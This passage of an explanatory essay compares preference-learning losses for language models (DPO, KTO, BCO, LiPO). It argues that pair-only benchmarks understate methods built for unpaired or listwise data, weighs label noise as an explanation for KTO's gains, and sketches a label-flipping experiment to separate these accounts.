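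The controlled comparisons are limited to the conditions under which DPO is easiest to use. Gorbatovski and colleagues deliberately studied fixed datasets of preference pairs, and Li gave almost every preference loss the same pairs from one task. Many of the other losses were designed to use data that DPO can't handle, or handles badly.

DPO has no loss for unpaired feedback such as a single thumbs up, so a company with only that kind of data gains from having KTO or BCO, even if both do slightly worse than DPO on pairs. A comparison in which every method receives pairs doesn't measure this benefit. It also leaves out the benefit of having more data, since the real choice may be between a small set of pairs and a much larger set of ratings.

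Label noise is another possible explanation. A loss that flattens for badly placed responses should help when those responses are often mislabelled, and do little otherwise. Correct answers to GSM8K problems are easy to verify, so Li's labels presumably contained few errors, and KTO had no consistent advantage over DPO on that data. It did lead in the original ablations, after training on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a model's ratings. This difference fits the noise explanation, but the two experiments also used different models, learning rates and training tasks.

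Tests that use only one chosen and one rejected response per prompt also put listwise losses at a disadvantage, because these losses were designed to use information from longer lists of responses.

This defence of loss design is sound, but it gives less support to the borrowed theories, because a loss could help for reasons unrelated to the field it came from. BCO uses unpaired data without prospect theory, and KTO's flattened curve and LiPO-λ's weights may both help simply by reducing the influence of unreliable labels.

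An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the share of wrong labels as well as the loss. Researchers could start with pairs whose order several people had confirmed, reverse 0%, 20% or 40% of them at random, and train with DPO, KTO and BCO at each level. They would tune each loss separately at each level, using short runs, and repeat the best settings with several seeds. If KTO's curve works by limiting the effect of wrong labels, its advantage should be small on clean labels and grow with the share of reversed ones. If it works because it matches how people value responses, it should also help on clean labels.
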